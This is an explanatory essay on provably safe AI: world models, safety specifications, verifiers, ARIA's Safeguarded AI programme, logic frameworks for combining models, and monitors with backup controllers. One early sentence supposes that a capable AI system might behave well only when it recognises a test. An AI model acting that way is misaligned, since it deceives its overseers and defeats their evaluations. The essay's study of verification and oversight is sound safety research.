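The reasons for trusting a choice of what to pass between chunks have to come from outside the formal system. For the slope, one can calculate that the error is exactly o, so it goes to zero as o does. For Bohr's atom, physicists had the measured spectrum in 1913 and a better theory about a decade later. Quantum mechanics gives the same energies of −13.6/n² electronvolts, but it gives the lowest state zero angular momentum, where Bohr's rule gives ħ. It was therefore safe to pass on the frequencies, but it would have been a mistake to pass on the angular momentum.

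Chris Mortensen, one of the developers of chunk and permeate, doubts how much the method can justify. In 2014, Benham, Mortensen and Priest applied it to the physicist Paul Dirac's delta function, which is zero everywhere except at one point but has an area of 1 under it. In a note to the paper, Mortensen dissents from Brown and Priest. He thinks people normally believe a conclusion because they believe all the premises behind it, and nobody can believe all the premises here. He therefore regards chunk and permeate as a useful aid to discovery rather than a method of proof, and points out that mathematicians kept looking for a consistent theory of the delta function until Laurent Schwartz supplied one.

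Mortensen's objection is strong for pure mathematics, where a proof is supposed to be enough by itself. It matters less in physics, where people can test a conclusion without believing everything they used to reach it.

The formal systems are still useful because they can show that a plausible policy fails, as Brown and Priest did for the rule of letting through whatever is consistent. Their 2004 paper also includes results about when each chunk stays consistent after new statements arrive. A scientist relying on physical judgement is unlikely to notice either kind of fact.

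Using a paraconsistent logic or dividing assumptions into chunks requires people to write down the restrictions on their reasoning. A physicist who derives that a hydrogen atom collapses knows that something has gone wrong, because hydrogen exists. A program that draws conclusions from a large database has no such check unless someone supplies one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no general procedure can find every hidden contradiction. With classical logic, a single unnoticed contradiction could support a false answer to any question. A paraconsistent logic or a set of chunks limits that damage, though the program can still give wrong answers if the chunks are badly chosen.

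## What do proposals for provably safe AI ask of a world model?

A proof that an AI system is safe has to start from assumptions about the world in which the system acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals that express these assumptions in an explicit mathematical model.

Proponents of provably safe AI think testing alone cannot give enough confidence in powerful systems. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble is probably fairly safe on those roads, but that may change if other drivers learn to push in front of such cars. A capable AI system might also behave well only when it recognises a test.

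### Three components

A guaranteed safe system comes with:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls the water in a tank one metre deep, and the specification is that the tank must never overflow. In the world model, pumping raises the water by 5 to 15 centimetres a minute and draining lowers it by 5 to 15. The controller pumps when the water is below 50 centimetres and drains otherwise. Pumping therefore never takes the water above 65 centimetres, and draining only lowers it, so a tank that starts half full never overflows.

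If rain comes in through an open hatch and adds 30 centimetres a minute, the tank overflows. The proof contains no mistake, but the world model left out the rain. In the formal version of the definition, the specification gives a score between 0 and 1 to a controller and a world model together, never to the controller alone, and the verifier calculates or estimates this score.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask that the world model cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification. The model can ignore everything else, such as the colour of the tank. How much it must include depends on the AI system's task. For a system that translates code between programming languages, it only has to state which inputs the programs may receive and what an attacker can do. For a system that diagnoses diseases, they ask for a model of the human body, and for one that stabilises the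 climate, a model of how the climate responds to interventions.

Some specifications also require the model to describe counterfactuals. One example in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. To check this, the verifier needs a model that includes injuries and can predict what would have happened if the controller had done nothing.

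### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The tank examples here are illustrations.

| Level | World model | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions only implicit in the training data and the system's design | The controller has learned from records of other tanks |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | A neural network predicts the water level |
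| 2 | A trained program that generates causal models with probabilities, which people test by checking that it takes their own models seriously enough | The program proposes many models of the tank, including the engineers' |
| 3 | One or more such causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers check every equation |
| 4 | Models that someone has formally proved to be sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | A proof from physics shows that the pump cannot add more than 15 centimetres a minute |
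| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | "The controller never pumps when the gauge reads 50 or more" |

Level 5 gives the strongest guarantee because it needs no facts about the tank, but it limits what people can prove. If the gauge sticks at 40, the controller will satisfy the guarantee in the table but still flood the room. Even this guarantee assumes that the computer runs the program correctly, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware.

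One system can use models of different levels for different parts of the world, such as a strong model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect engineers to build models by hand where they know or control the environment, as they do for aircraft controllers, and put these models at Level 4 or 5. That seems too high. An engineer's model of an aircraft relies on measured coefficients that nobody has derived from fundamental laws, so by the definitions above it belongs at Level 3.

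For more complicated settings, they suggest that language models could write the world model as a probabilistic program that people could read. This would reach Level 2 or 3, possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the program.

### Sound abstraction

A sound abstraction is a simpler model that allows every behaviour the detailed system can show, and perhaps more. Dalrymple and colleagues define it by the formula

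f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

Here f is one step of the detailed system, a matches each detailed state with the coarse states that describe it, and g is one step of the simpler model. (The small circle usually tells mathematicians to work from right to left, but this formula makes sense only from left to right.) The paper's version involves probabilities. The idea is easier to see without them, if f and g give the set of states that can come next and ⪯ means "is contained in". The formula then compares two routes:

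1. Take one step in the detailed system, then describe the result coarsely.
2. Describe the starting state coarsely, then take one step in the simpler model.

The simpler model is sound if the second route always allows everything that the first can produce.

A coarse model of the tank might have only three states: "low" for water below 50 centimetres, "high" from 50 to 100 and "overflowing" above that. The table shows the check for a few levels.

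| Action | Level now | Level a minute later | Coarse description | What the coarse model allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 20 cm | 25 to 35 cm | low | low or high |
| Pump | 45 cm | 50 to 60 cm | high | low or high |
| Drain | 60 cm | 45 to 55 cm | low or high | low or high |
| Pump | 90 cm | 95 to 105 cm | high or overflowing | high or overflowing |

The controller pumps only when the water is low and drains only when it is high, so the coarse model never reaches the "overflowing" state. Since the coarse model allows everything the real tank can do, the real tank can't overflow either. The verifier has to check only two cases instead of every possible water level.

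The coarse model also allows things that can't happen, such as the water staying low forever while the pump runs. A real pump would lift it past 50 centimetres within ten minutes. This makes the model less accurate, but a safety proof based on it still holds. But a model that allows too much makes a proof impossible. If the model had a single state for both low and high water, it couldn't represent when the controller pumps, so it would have to allow pumping into a nearly full tank. The model would still be sound, but the verifier could no longer prove that the tank is safe.

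A sound model can therefore be less accurate than an unsound one. The statement "pumping raises the water by 10 centimetres a minute" predicts the level far better than the three-state model, but it isn't sound, because the pump sometimes adds 12. Most ordinary scientific models are unsound in the same way. The builder's model of the ground as flat, for example, is sound only if it includes a margin of error that covers the earth's curve.

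A modeller who wants soundness has to guarantee the margin of error. Estimates of the error, such as those nuclear physicists make, would not be enough.

### One model, a set or a distribution

The definition allows a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them. Suppose engineers have two models of a pump, with estimated chances of an overflow this year of 0.1 percent and 5 percent.

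- If they use only the first model, the guarantee is 0.1 percent.
- If they use both as a set, the verifier has to satisfy the specification for each, so the guarantee is 5 percent.
- If they give the first model a 90 percent chance of being right and the other 10 percent, the guarantee is 0.59 percent.

Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Under Bayesian uncertainty, we know how likely each model is, so we can use a distribution over models. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, nobody can assign those probabilities, so we use a set of models instead.

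Proposals for provably safe AI suggest that a world model represent human behaviour as the set of everything a person might do. A model of people that was both accurate and readable would be very hard to build, and they point out that it would itself amount to a human-level AI. With a set, a self-driving car could assume, for example, that a pedestrian may move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. Someone standing 2 metres from the lane could then reach it within 0.7 seconds. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop in that time only if it is travelling below about 19 kilometres an hour. The proof would be easy, but the car would have to drive slowly past every bus stop. To let it go faster, someone has to rule out some of the pedestrian's possible movements, and the guarantee then depends on that judgement.

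### What if the model is wrong?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a verifier can account for a world model's uncertainty, in reply to critics who say the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets the specification in the model, then the system should meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

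With one step a minute and an ε of one in a million, this gives 99.9 percent for a day but only 59 percent for a year, so the paper suggests approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. But the value of ε is a belief about the real world, which the verifier can't prove.

Their next reply is that an AI system can threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This doesn't follow, because an AI system might have a model good enough to carry out one harmful plan even if nobody has a model that covers every way it could cause harm.

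They also argue, more convincingly, that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. People can audit an explicit assumption, and a program can check for signs that it is failing. If the water in the tank rises while the controller is draining it, the model must be wrong, and a backup system can take over. This helps only if the error shows up in the measurements early enough and the backup doesn't rely on the same mistake.

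### Building up from physics

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023), subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI". Dalrymple and colleagues describe Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal as starting with simple sensors, memory devices and processors. Engineers would prove from physics that each meets its specification, then combine them into larger systems whose proofs rely on the proofs of the parts. Early products might include DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. The 2024 paper is more cautious and says that guaranteed safe AI may not be the only way to get such guarantees.

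The paper nevertheless describes, as "a very ambitious approach", world models verified to be sound abstractions of the basic laws of physics. Known physics is incomplete, but some of what it leaves out, such as gravity's quantum effects, doesn't seem to matter for today's AI systems. The specification would also have to keep the system within the conditions where the known laws are accurate. Even then, physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from observation.

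Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making the calculations manageable by using approximate models as modules of one another, much as science treats fluids as made of molecules, molecules as made of atoms, and atoms as made of elementary particles. A proof, though, would need a guaranteed bound on the error in each link between models. The 2025 derivation of fluid equations from colliding spheres is about the best available example of such a link, but it gives no useful error estimate for real air.

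### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple, its first director, published the programme's thesis in February 2024. He wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let an autonomous agent act only within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would help experts write a world model and a specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify.

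The programme had three strands, for tools, machine learning and applications. The machine-learning strand aimed at world models of Levels 2 to 4. For early applications, Dalrymple looked for problems that are "known in principle" and "predictable in principle", where the main difficulty is the number of components. Balancing an electricity grid fits this description well. Weather prediction, also on his list, fits less well because small errors in the starting conditions grow so quickly.

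In April 2025, ARIA planned to give one organisation an £18 million grant for the machine-learning strand (ARIA, 2025). It cancelled the strand late that year and moved the money to tools. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that general AI models had improved so fast that building better tools for them made more sense than training specialised systems. ARIA also dropped a planned call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It said that events had disproved its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

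Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. Ammann added in version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, for example by helping AI agents write software that provably works.

A world model is much easier to build for software, because people designed most of the world that a program runs in. Ammann cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which held up when teams of testers attacked real systems that used it, including a manned helicopter. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes funding of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds a cybersecurity product. AI will verify each product, and another team will attack it with AI tools.

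### A common language for models

Both versions of the thesis call for a common language in which people can write and combine many kinds of model. Dalrymple argued that nobody can list in advance all the kinds of things a world model might need, so he wanted a "meta-ontology", a framework in which people can define new kinds of things as needed. He wanted to unify modelling languages including differential equations, Markov processes (in which the next state depends only on the present one), Petri nets (diagrams of how resources move through a process) and probabilistic programs.

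Ammann keeps this plan and calls the framework a "common substrate", to be built on category theory, the mathematics of how structures relate and combine. It should handle continuous and discrete states, and changes that are certain, random or unknown. She compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which most database software still uses. In August 2026, ARIA listed 22 theory projects, 15 of which were still active. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the resulting languages should let people "soundly over approximate" a wide range of applications, so the programme still requires sound abstraction.

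Ammann treats scientific models differently because, in subjects such as climate, epidemics and the economy, the causes are uncertain and the evidence is varied. She says such models may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". The aim is to make them easier to audit and combine, not to certify a system that acts alone.

If one team assumes that patients are infectious for five days when modelling how an epidemic spreads, and another assumes ten when planning hospital isolation wards, a program can detect the conflict without knowing the right number. If both teams assume seven days and the truth is twelve, the program will find nothing wrong. Ammann doesn't specify whether the models would have to be consistent with each other, with the data or only internally.

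## Can one formal framework hold models written in different logics?

A program can detect that one epidemic model assumes five infectious days and another assumes ten only if it can read both models and identify the two numbers as the same quantity. This is hard if the models are in different languages, since one might consist of differential equations while the other uses a logic that describes the order of events. Computer scientists met the same problem in the late 1970s while writing precise specifications for software.

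### What counts as a logic

In *Institutions*, Goguen and Burstall complained of a "population explosion" among the logics in computing, made worse by theorem provers that each came with its own logic. They wanted to prove general results once for all of these logics, so they defined a logic in a way that leaves out the details, and called it an institution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory*, the name was half a joke about the groups that had formed around specification languages, each with its own conferences and user groups.

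An institution has four parts:

- signatures, which are vocabularies
- sentences, which people can write with the symbols in a given signature
- structures, each of which settles whether any given sentence is true (logicians call these "models", but they are not models in the scientist's sense)
- a satisfaction relation, which pairs each structure with the sentences that are true in it.

These parts have to fit together in one way. Suppose σ is a change of vocabulary, e is a sentence in the old vocabulary and M′ is a structure for the new one. Then

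M′ ⊨ σ(e) if and only if M′|σ ⊨ e

Here ⊨ means "makes true", σ(e) is the sentence e rewritten in the new symbols, and M′|σ is the structure M′ described in the old symbols. Goguen and Burstall's slogan for this is "Truth is invariant under change of notation."

For example, an engineer uses two symbols, "pump" (the pump is on) and "full" (the tank is full). A colleague writes P and F for these and adds A for an alarm, so the engineer's sentence "pump and not full" becomes "P and not F". In a structure where P and A are true and F is false, the rewritten sentence is true. Described in the engineer's symbols, the same structure has the pump on and the tank not full, so the original sentence is also true. If F is true instead, both sentences are false.

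The condition holds even if someone carelessly renames both "pump" and "full" to S. The sentence "pump and not full" then becomes "S and not S", which no structure makes true. Any structure for S, translated back, gives "pump" and "full" the same value, so "pump and not full" is false there too. The condition ensures that people draw the right consequences from a change of symbols, but it doesn't stop them from merging two symbols that mean different things.

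Some logics fail the condition. For example, a logic could have a sentence that means "everything in the vocabulary is true". If P and F are true and A is false, this sentence is true in the engineer's vocabulary, which has no alarm, but false in the colleague's, which does. Some computer scientists have therefore called the condition too strict. Its defenders reply that almost all the general results depend on it, and that such failures come from allowing the wrong changes of vocabulary. In this example, forbidding changes that add symbols does remove the failure.

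### Translating between logics

To use several logics together, people need translations between them. A translation rewrites each sentence e of one logic as a sentence α(e) of another, and turns each structure M′ of the second logic back into a structure β(M′) of the first. It has to satisfy the same kind of condition:

M′ ⊨ α(e) if and only if β(M′) ⊨ e

If a logic is convenient to write in but has no good theorem prover, people can translate their sentences into a logic that has one and prove them there.

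When a statement is translated into another logic and proved there, the proof is reliable for the original logic if every structure of the original logic has a counterpart in the new one. Suppose the symbol x can stand for any real number in the original logic but only for a whole number in the new one. An equation such as x² = 4 has the same truth value for a given whole number in both logics, so the translation preserves truth. But a prover for the new logic can prove that x² is never 2, which is false in the original logic because x might be √2.

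### A tool, a standard and a proof about maps

In *The Heterogeneous Tool Set*, Mossakowski, Maeder and Lüttich describe Hets, a program that works with a network of logics and translations. They rejected merging all the logics into one, which they thought would be unmanageable and perhaps inconsistent. Instead, Hets labels each sentence with its logic. No sentence can mix the connectives of two logics, and the logics interact only through translations.

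In the version they describe, only three of the ten logics had their own provers. To prove something in one of the others, Hets finds the shortest chain of translations to a logic with a prover, though the user can choose a different chain. They estimated that adding a logic by writing a translation is at least ten times simpler than connecting a new prover.

Their main example concerns eight relations that geographic software uses to describe how two regions lie relative to each other, such as "touches from outside" and "lies inside without touching the edge". If we know how one region relates to a second and how the second relates to a third, a table shows which relations are possible between the first and the third. For example, if a garden touches a pond from outside, and the pond lies inside a park without touching its edge, then the garden must at least partly overlap the park. The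 table has 64 entries, and Mossakowski and colleagues had already found errors in published tables of this kind.

They proved that the table is correct when the regions are discs in any space that has distances. This took two logics:

1. Defining a disc requires a logic that can describe sets of points, and proofs in it usually need human guidance. The team used the interactive prover Isabelle to show that discs satisfy a few basic axioms about when regions connect. This took only four theorems.
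2. They then had to derive the properties behind the table from those axioms. This took 95 theorems, but in a simpler logic, so the automatic prover SPASS could handle them.

Splitting the work this way saved a lot of labour. But the two theories describe the same discs and never contradict each other, so the example doesn't show what happens when models conflict.

The approach has also become an industry standard, the Object Management Group's *Distributed Ontology, Model, and Specification Language* (DOL, 2018). DOL lets people keep their theories in the languages they already use and adds ways to relate and combine them. To unite two theories, one writes "and" between their names. *Generic Ontology Design Patterns* (2020), which is about OWL, a common language for describing concepts on the web, warns that the result may no longer belong to the language of the original theories. A prover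 that can handle each theory separately may therefore be unable to handle both together.

### Two theories of one pipe

Goguen and Burstall proved that if the vocabularies of a logic can be combined, its theories can be combined too. The combined theory includes each shared symbol once, keeps the other symbols separate and contains the sentences of both theories.

The two friction laws for pipes illustrate how this affects conflicting models. Suppose water flows at 0.15 metres per second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide, giving a Reynolds number of 3,000. Let Δp be the pressure drop in pascals per metre. Each theory also has its own friction factor.

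- Laminar theory: f₁ = 64/3,000 and Δp = 562.5 f₁
- Turbulent theory: f₂ = 0.3164/3,000^0.25 and Δp = 562.5 f₂

The theories share only the symbol Δp, so the glued vocabulary is Δp, f₁ and f₂. A structure assigns a number to each. The laminar sentences are true together only if Δp is 12, and the turbulent ones only if it is 24, so no structure makes all four true. In classical logic, a sentence follows from a theory if it is true in every structure that satisfies the theory. No structure satisfies the glued theory, so explosion occurs again and every sentence follows from it.

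The theories may be written in different logics. The laminar law follows from the Navier–Stokes equations, so someone might state it in a logic that can express calculus and state the turbulent law in a simpler one. Hets can translate the simpler theory into the richer logic, but a translation preserves truth, so the figures still contradict each other.

Adding margins of error doesn't help much, because the two predictions overlap only if each margin is at least a third. An engineer can instead restore consistency by adding to each law a condition that limits it to its regime. The theories then have to share the Reynolds number as well as Δp. These conditions can be added in several ways, with very different results.

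| How the engineer combines the laws | Pressure drop allowed at a Reynolds number of 3,000 |
|---|---|
| Both laws apply | None |
| Each law has its own symbol for the pressure drop | 12 for one symbol, 24 for the other |
| Laminar law below 2,000, turbulent law above 4,000 | Any number at all |
| Laminar law below 2,500, turbulent law above | 24 |
| Laminar law below 50,000, turbulent law above | 12 |

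Only the first row is inconsistent. The third row is the least misleading, but at this flow its theory doesn't rule out a pressure drop of a million pascals. The engineer could add the claim that the drop lies between 12 and 24 pascals, but the justification would come from experiments. The last row is also consistent, although it extends the laminar law to flows that are normally turbulent.

A framework of this kind lets people state a conflict between laws exactly, and a prover that can do the arithmetic will find it. But the framework can't settle which law is right. A paraconsistent logic can't either, though it would keep the contradiction from making every statement provable.

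A consistency check can also miss some conflicts. If the engineer doesn't specify the flow rate and asserts both laws without conditions, the combined theory is consistent, because the laws agree at a Reynolds number of about 1,190. But it implies that the water always flows at that Reynolds number. If she applies the laminar law below 3,500 and the turbulent law above 2,500, the theory is again consistent, but it implies that the Reynolds number is never between 2,500 and 3,500. To find these mistakes, she has to check that the theory is consistent with every flow rate that can occur in the pipe.

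### Joining systems

People building a world model want to join systems that affect each other over time, such as a pump and a tank, and to replace each with a simpler version. The Safeguarded AI programme has funded mathematicians to work on this with category theory. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) records an emerging consensus that systems and specifications should each form a double category.

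A category consists of objects and arrows between them, and a double category has two kinds of arrow. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) develops a version in which the objects are interfaces, the places where a system affects others. One kind of arrow describes how interfaces interact, as when a pump's outlet feeds a tank's inlet. The other relates a detailed interface to a simpler one. Each system has an interface, and maps go from detailed systems to simpler ones.

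Suppose engineers have simple models of a pump and a tank. If the pump model gives the flow as "slow" or "fast" but the tank model takes it in centimetres per minute, the engineers can't join the two, even if each is a good simplification. If both models simplify the flow in the same way, the engineers can join them and know that the result simplifies the real pump joined to the real tank. Earlier categorical theories either related only systems with identical interfaces or required dividing every interface into inputs and outputs.

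Libkind and Myers's framework also covers systems joined by shared variables. The behaviours of the combined system are those in which the parts give the shared variables the same values. If we join the two theories of the pipe by sharing Δp, they never give it the same value, so the combined system has no behaviours. The newer mathematics therefore gives the same result as an institution, and it can't resolve the conflict either.

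Libkind and Myers also acknowledge that one can't always work out all of a combined system's behavior from the behavior of its parts. For example, in the simplest models of foxes and rabbits, foxes alone die out and rabbits alone multiply without limit, but together their numbers rise and fall in cycles.

### What the projects have delivered

Myers leads a project on double categorical systems theory for the programme. His 2025 paper with Libkind is purely theoretical. It gives general ways to construct such frameworks for differential equations, Petri nets and several kinds of state machine. Myers and Libkind describe the paper as the start of a research programme.

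Independent researcher Matteo Capucci has funding to develop a theory of specification languages, the logics in which people would state what a system must do. ARIA lists his project but reports no results from it. ARIA asked its theory teams for a single, dissertation-length definition of the new languages.

Jade Master's project on Petri nets has come closer to practical use. According to Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, her team received £279,000 from ARIA and developed a method for checking Petri nets by random sampling. The modelling tool Petrinaut now uses this method. Sampling can indicate that a bad outcome is rare, but it doesn't prove that the outcome is impossible.

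The most usable result so far is probably CatColab, a web application in which people build formal models together. Topos Institute, a research group for applied category theory, introduced it in October 2024. Users choose a logic, such as one for Petri nets or stock-flow diagrams, which show quantities and the rates at which they change. According to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (June 2026), users can now combine models in every one of its logics by sharing variables. For example, someone could join an epidemic model to a hospital model by making the number of infected people a stock in both.

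CatColab also shows a limit of the categorical approach. Its design treats every model as a category, but Patterson (2026), in *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories*, argued that this isn't useful for many scientific models, especially quantitative ones such as differential equations and stock-flow diagrams. He proposed handling these with ordinary sets, within the same general framework. In July, Cuffaro (2026), in *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab*, still described connecting CatColab to Decapodes, a program for physical simulations, as an integration problem. These plans are sensible, but most physical world models need differential equations, and CatColab has yet to be tested on this hardest case.

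### Can it work at scale?

One objection is that real systems are too large to check. A tank with three possible states is easy to check, but 20 such tanks have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combined states. Master's team calls this state-space explosion and hopes to manage it with theorems that let people check the parts separately. If each tank's safety depends only on its own pump, 20 small checks are enough.

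This reply works only when the parts are fairly independent. Suppose the 20 tanks empty into one drain that can take 100 litres a minute, and each tank releases up to 15. Someone who knows only each tank's maximum has to allow for 300 litres a minute, so they can't prove that the drain is big enough. If a timer lets only two tanks empty at once, the drain never receives more than 30, but proving this requires describing how the tanks work together.

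Some evidence suggests that dividing up the work helps. Mossakowski and colleagues report that Hets's method for tracking proofs had already handled industrial projects with hundreds of specifications. But engineers write those specifications to fit together, which is easier than joining scientific models that different people built for different purposes.

ARIA replied in 2024 that AI was rapidly getting better at writing code and proofs, so people could use modelling languages that would previously have taken too much work. This is a good reply to the objection about labour, since an automatic prover can take over tedious work such as proving 95 theorems. It helps less with deciding what the symbols mean. Twenty models have 190 pairs, and for each pair someone has to decide which quantities are the same. If one model gives the pressure drop per metre and another gives it for a ten-metre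 pipe, merging the symbols produces a contradiction, 12 against 120, even though the models agree. If both give it per metre but use separate symbols, any real disagreement stays hidden.

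## Can a proof of safety rest on models that disagree?

An engineer who asserts the laminar and turbulent friction laws together, with no conditions on either, gets a theory from which every statement follows. If she used it as the world model for an AI system, she could prove the system safe whatever it did. This suggests an argument against resting AI safety on a formal world model:

1. A proof that an AI system is safe is relative to a world model.
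2. No model simple enough to calculate with is accurate in every regime that a capable AI system could reach.
3. A proof that covers everything the system could do must therefore join several models, each accurate in its own regime, and these contradict each other.
4. A contradiction entails every statement, including the statement that the system is safe.
5. So people could find such a proof whether or not the system was safe, and it would tell them nothing.

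The argument is reconstructed from points that critics of provable safety and philosophers of science have made separately. The critic Andrew Dickson comes closest to the first two steps. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes him as saying that any guarantees would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. One of his examples is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but nobody had proved that it would land or that its transistors would work.

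Nobody disputes step 1, which is part of the definition of guaranteed safe AI. Step 2 generalises from particular cases, but it is plausible. The Navier–Stokes equations fail for thin gases, the Boltzmann equation fails for liquids, and an AI system might have to deal with people as well as fluids. Step 3 is the weak one, as a small example shows.

### Two models of a cold store

Suppose an AI system runs a cold store that is at 7 degrees and must stay below 10, and it has to decide whether to let in a warm delivery. Model A treats the air as still and predicts that the delivery will warm the store by 1 to 2 degrees. Model B treats the air as circulating and predicts a rise of 3 to 4 degrees.

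| World model | Temperatures it allows | What the verifier can prove |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 8 to 9 | The delivery is safe |
| B alone | 10 to 11 | The delivery breaks the limit |
| A and B asserted together | None | Anything |
| Everything that A or B allows | 8 to 9 and 10 to 11 | Neither |

In the third row, no rise is both between 1 and 2 degrees and between 3 and 4, so the world model allows no temperatures. The verifier checks that every temperature the world model allows is below 10 degrees, and this check succeeds because there are no temperatures to fail it. The verifier could prove in the same way that the store will end up above 100 degrees.

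*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) shows how people can reasonably arrive at the third row. It identifies a component with the set of behaviours it can show, so joining two components means keeping only the behaviours in both sets. That is right for a pump and a tank, since each limits what the other can do, but wrong for two rival descriptions of the same store.

AI provers could make it more dangerous to combine inconsistent models as axioms. Ammann's 2026 thesis describes a planned database in which many AI agents store theorems with their proofs, and every stored theorem is true if the axioms are. If one team entered model A as an axiom and another entered model B, an agent trying to prove that the delivery is safe might well find the contradiction, because any statement is easy to prove from a contradiction.

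An easy defence is to ask, before trusting a proof, for one example of a behaviour that the world model allows. For A and B together, there isn't one. A simulation usually passes this test automatically, because running it produces an example. Step 4 therefore mostly threatens world models that consist of a list of statements. A model that passes the test can still be false.

### Allowing everything that either model allows

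Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI, engineers can use A and B as a set, as in the fourth row of the table, without asserting both. This undermines step 3. A safety proof needs a sound model, but the model doesn't have to be accurate. "The rise is between 1 and 4 degrees" is vague, but it is consistent and covers both models. Ammann makes the same point with a model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50 degrees.

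A system that must be safe under both models has to be more cautious. With model A alone, it can accept a delivery whenever the store is below 8 degrees. To cover both models, it has to wait until the store is below 6, so it uses more electricity and turns some deliveries away.

Allowing for every possible behavior may be impractical when the system includes people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology. Suppose a verifier must approve each message that an AI system sends, and its model allows for anything a reader might do next. Under that model, harm could follow any message, so the verifier would have to refuse them all.

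Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, called it "risible" in the same discussion to claim that useful sound models of this kind are feasible, though he said he would love to see a demonstration and perhaps lose his bet. His scepticism is reasonable for an AI system that talks to people, but less so for a cold store.

Checking each model separately can miss a danger. Suppose two models predict how the temperature of a cold store changes from hour to hour. In one, it rises by 2 degrees in the first hour, falls by 2 in the second, and so on. In the other, it falls by 2 first, then rises by 2, and so on. A store that starts at 7 degrees never goes above 9 in either model. But if the first model is right in the first hour and the second model is right in the second, the temperature reaches 9 and then 11. Real systems can switch like this, as water does in a pipe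 where turbulence comes and goes. The verifier therefore has to allow for the correct model changing at any step.

The real behavior can also differ from what every model in the set predicts. For example, the deep-ocean and shallow-ocean formulas can agree on a wave speed that is higher than the real one, so allowing every speed that either formula allows would still exclude the real speed.

### Switching models and watching for mistakes

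Engineers would more often use each model only in its own regime, as with a regime map. Suppose the air in the store circulates only when a fan is on. The world model could then be that the temperature rises 1 to 2 degrees with the fan off and 3 to 4 degrees with it on. This model is consistent, and the system can safely accept a delivery at 7 degrees by turning the fan off first.

The boundary between the regimes is now an assumption of the proof. If someone leaves a door open, a draught may circulate the air while the fan is off, and a proof that uses the fan's switch to identify the regime will then apply to the wrong one.

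A monitor can catch some of these mistakes. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check whether the car is still in the conditions the world model assumes, and act before it leaves them. A backup system with fewer safety requirements and weaker assumptions about the road then takes over. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its designers found the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat hardest to model, and approximated it with three extra springs. They have no guaranteed bound on the error, but a monitor could compare the ball's real path with the predicted one and switch to a backup controller if they differ too much.

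Whether a monitor helps depends on how quickly things go wrong. Suppose the delivery warms the store steadily over an hour, starting from 7 degrees. After half an hour, the rise should be at most 1 degree if the air is still, but 1.5 to 2 degrees if there is a draught. A monitor that reads the thermometer then will detect a draught while the store is at 9 degrees or less. If the backup stops the warming within 10 minutes, the temperature reaches at most 9.7 degrees. If it takes 20 minutes, the temperature could reach 10.3.

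This calculation uses model B's highest figure, 4 degrees an hour, so the monitor still relies on a model that covers both cases. But that model has to be sound only until the backup has taken effect, which is much easier to arrange than soundness for a whole year. Ammann describes a controller design that uses this fact. The verifier checks that for the next couple of steps the system will stay in a state from which a simpler controller can rescue it, rather than that the main controller will always be safe. This partly answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees would cover only short periods.

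A safety guarantee relative to a model depends on the model being right, and monitoring is useful because it checks part of that condition. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", which would be true of an unconditional guarantee. Still, he has a point about the word "guaranteed". Another commenter, who works on guaranteed safe AI, called it a misnomer if people see the approach as one imperfect layer of protection among several.

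Errors at the boundaries between models' regimes can lower a safety bound far more than errors within them. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ for n steps, each with a chance ε of model error. Suppose a system makes a decision every second, and each model is wrong one time in a billion within its regime. Over a year, the bound is 97 percent. If the system also changes models ten times a day, and one change in a thousand comes too late, the year's 3,650 changes lower the bound to about 2.5 percent.

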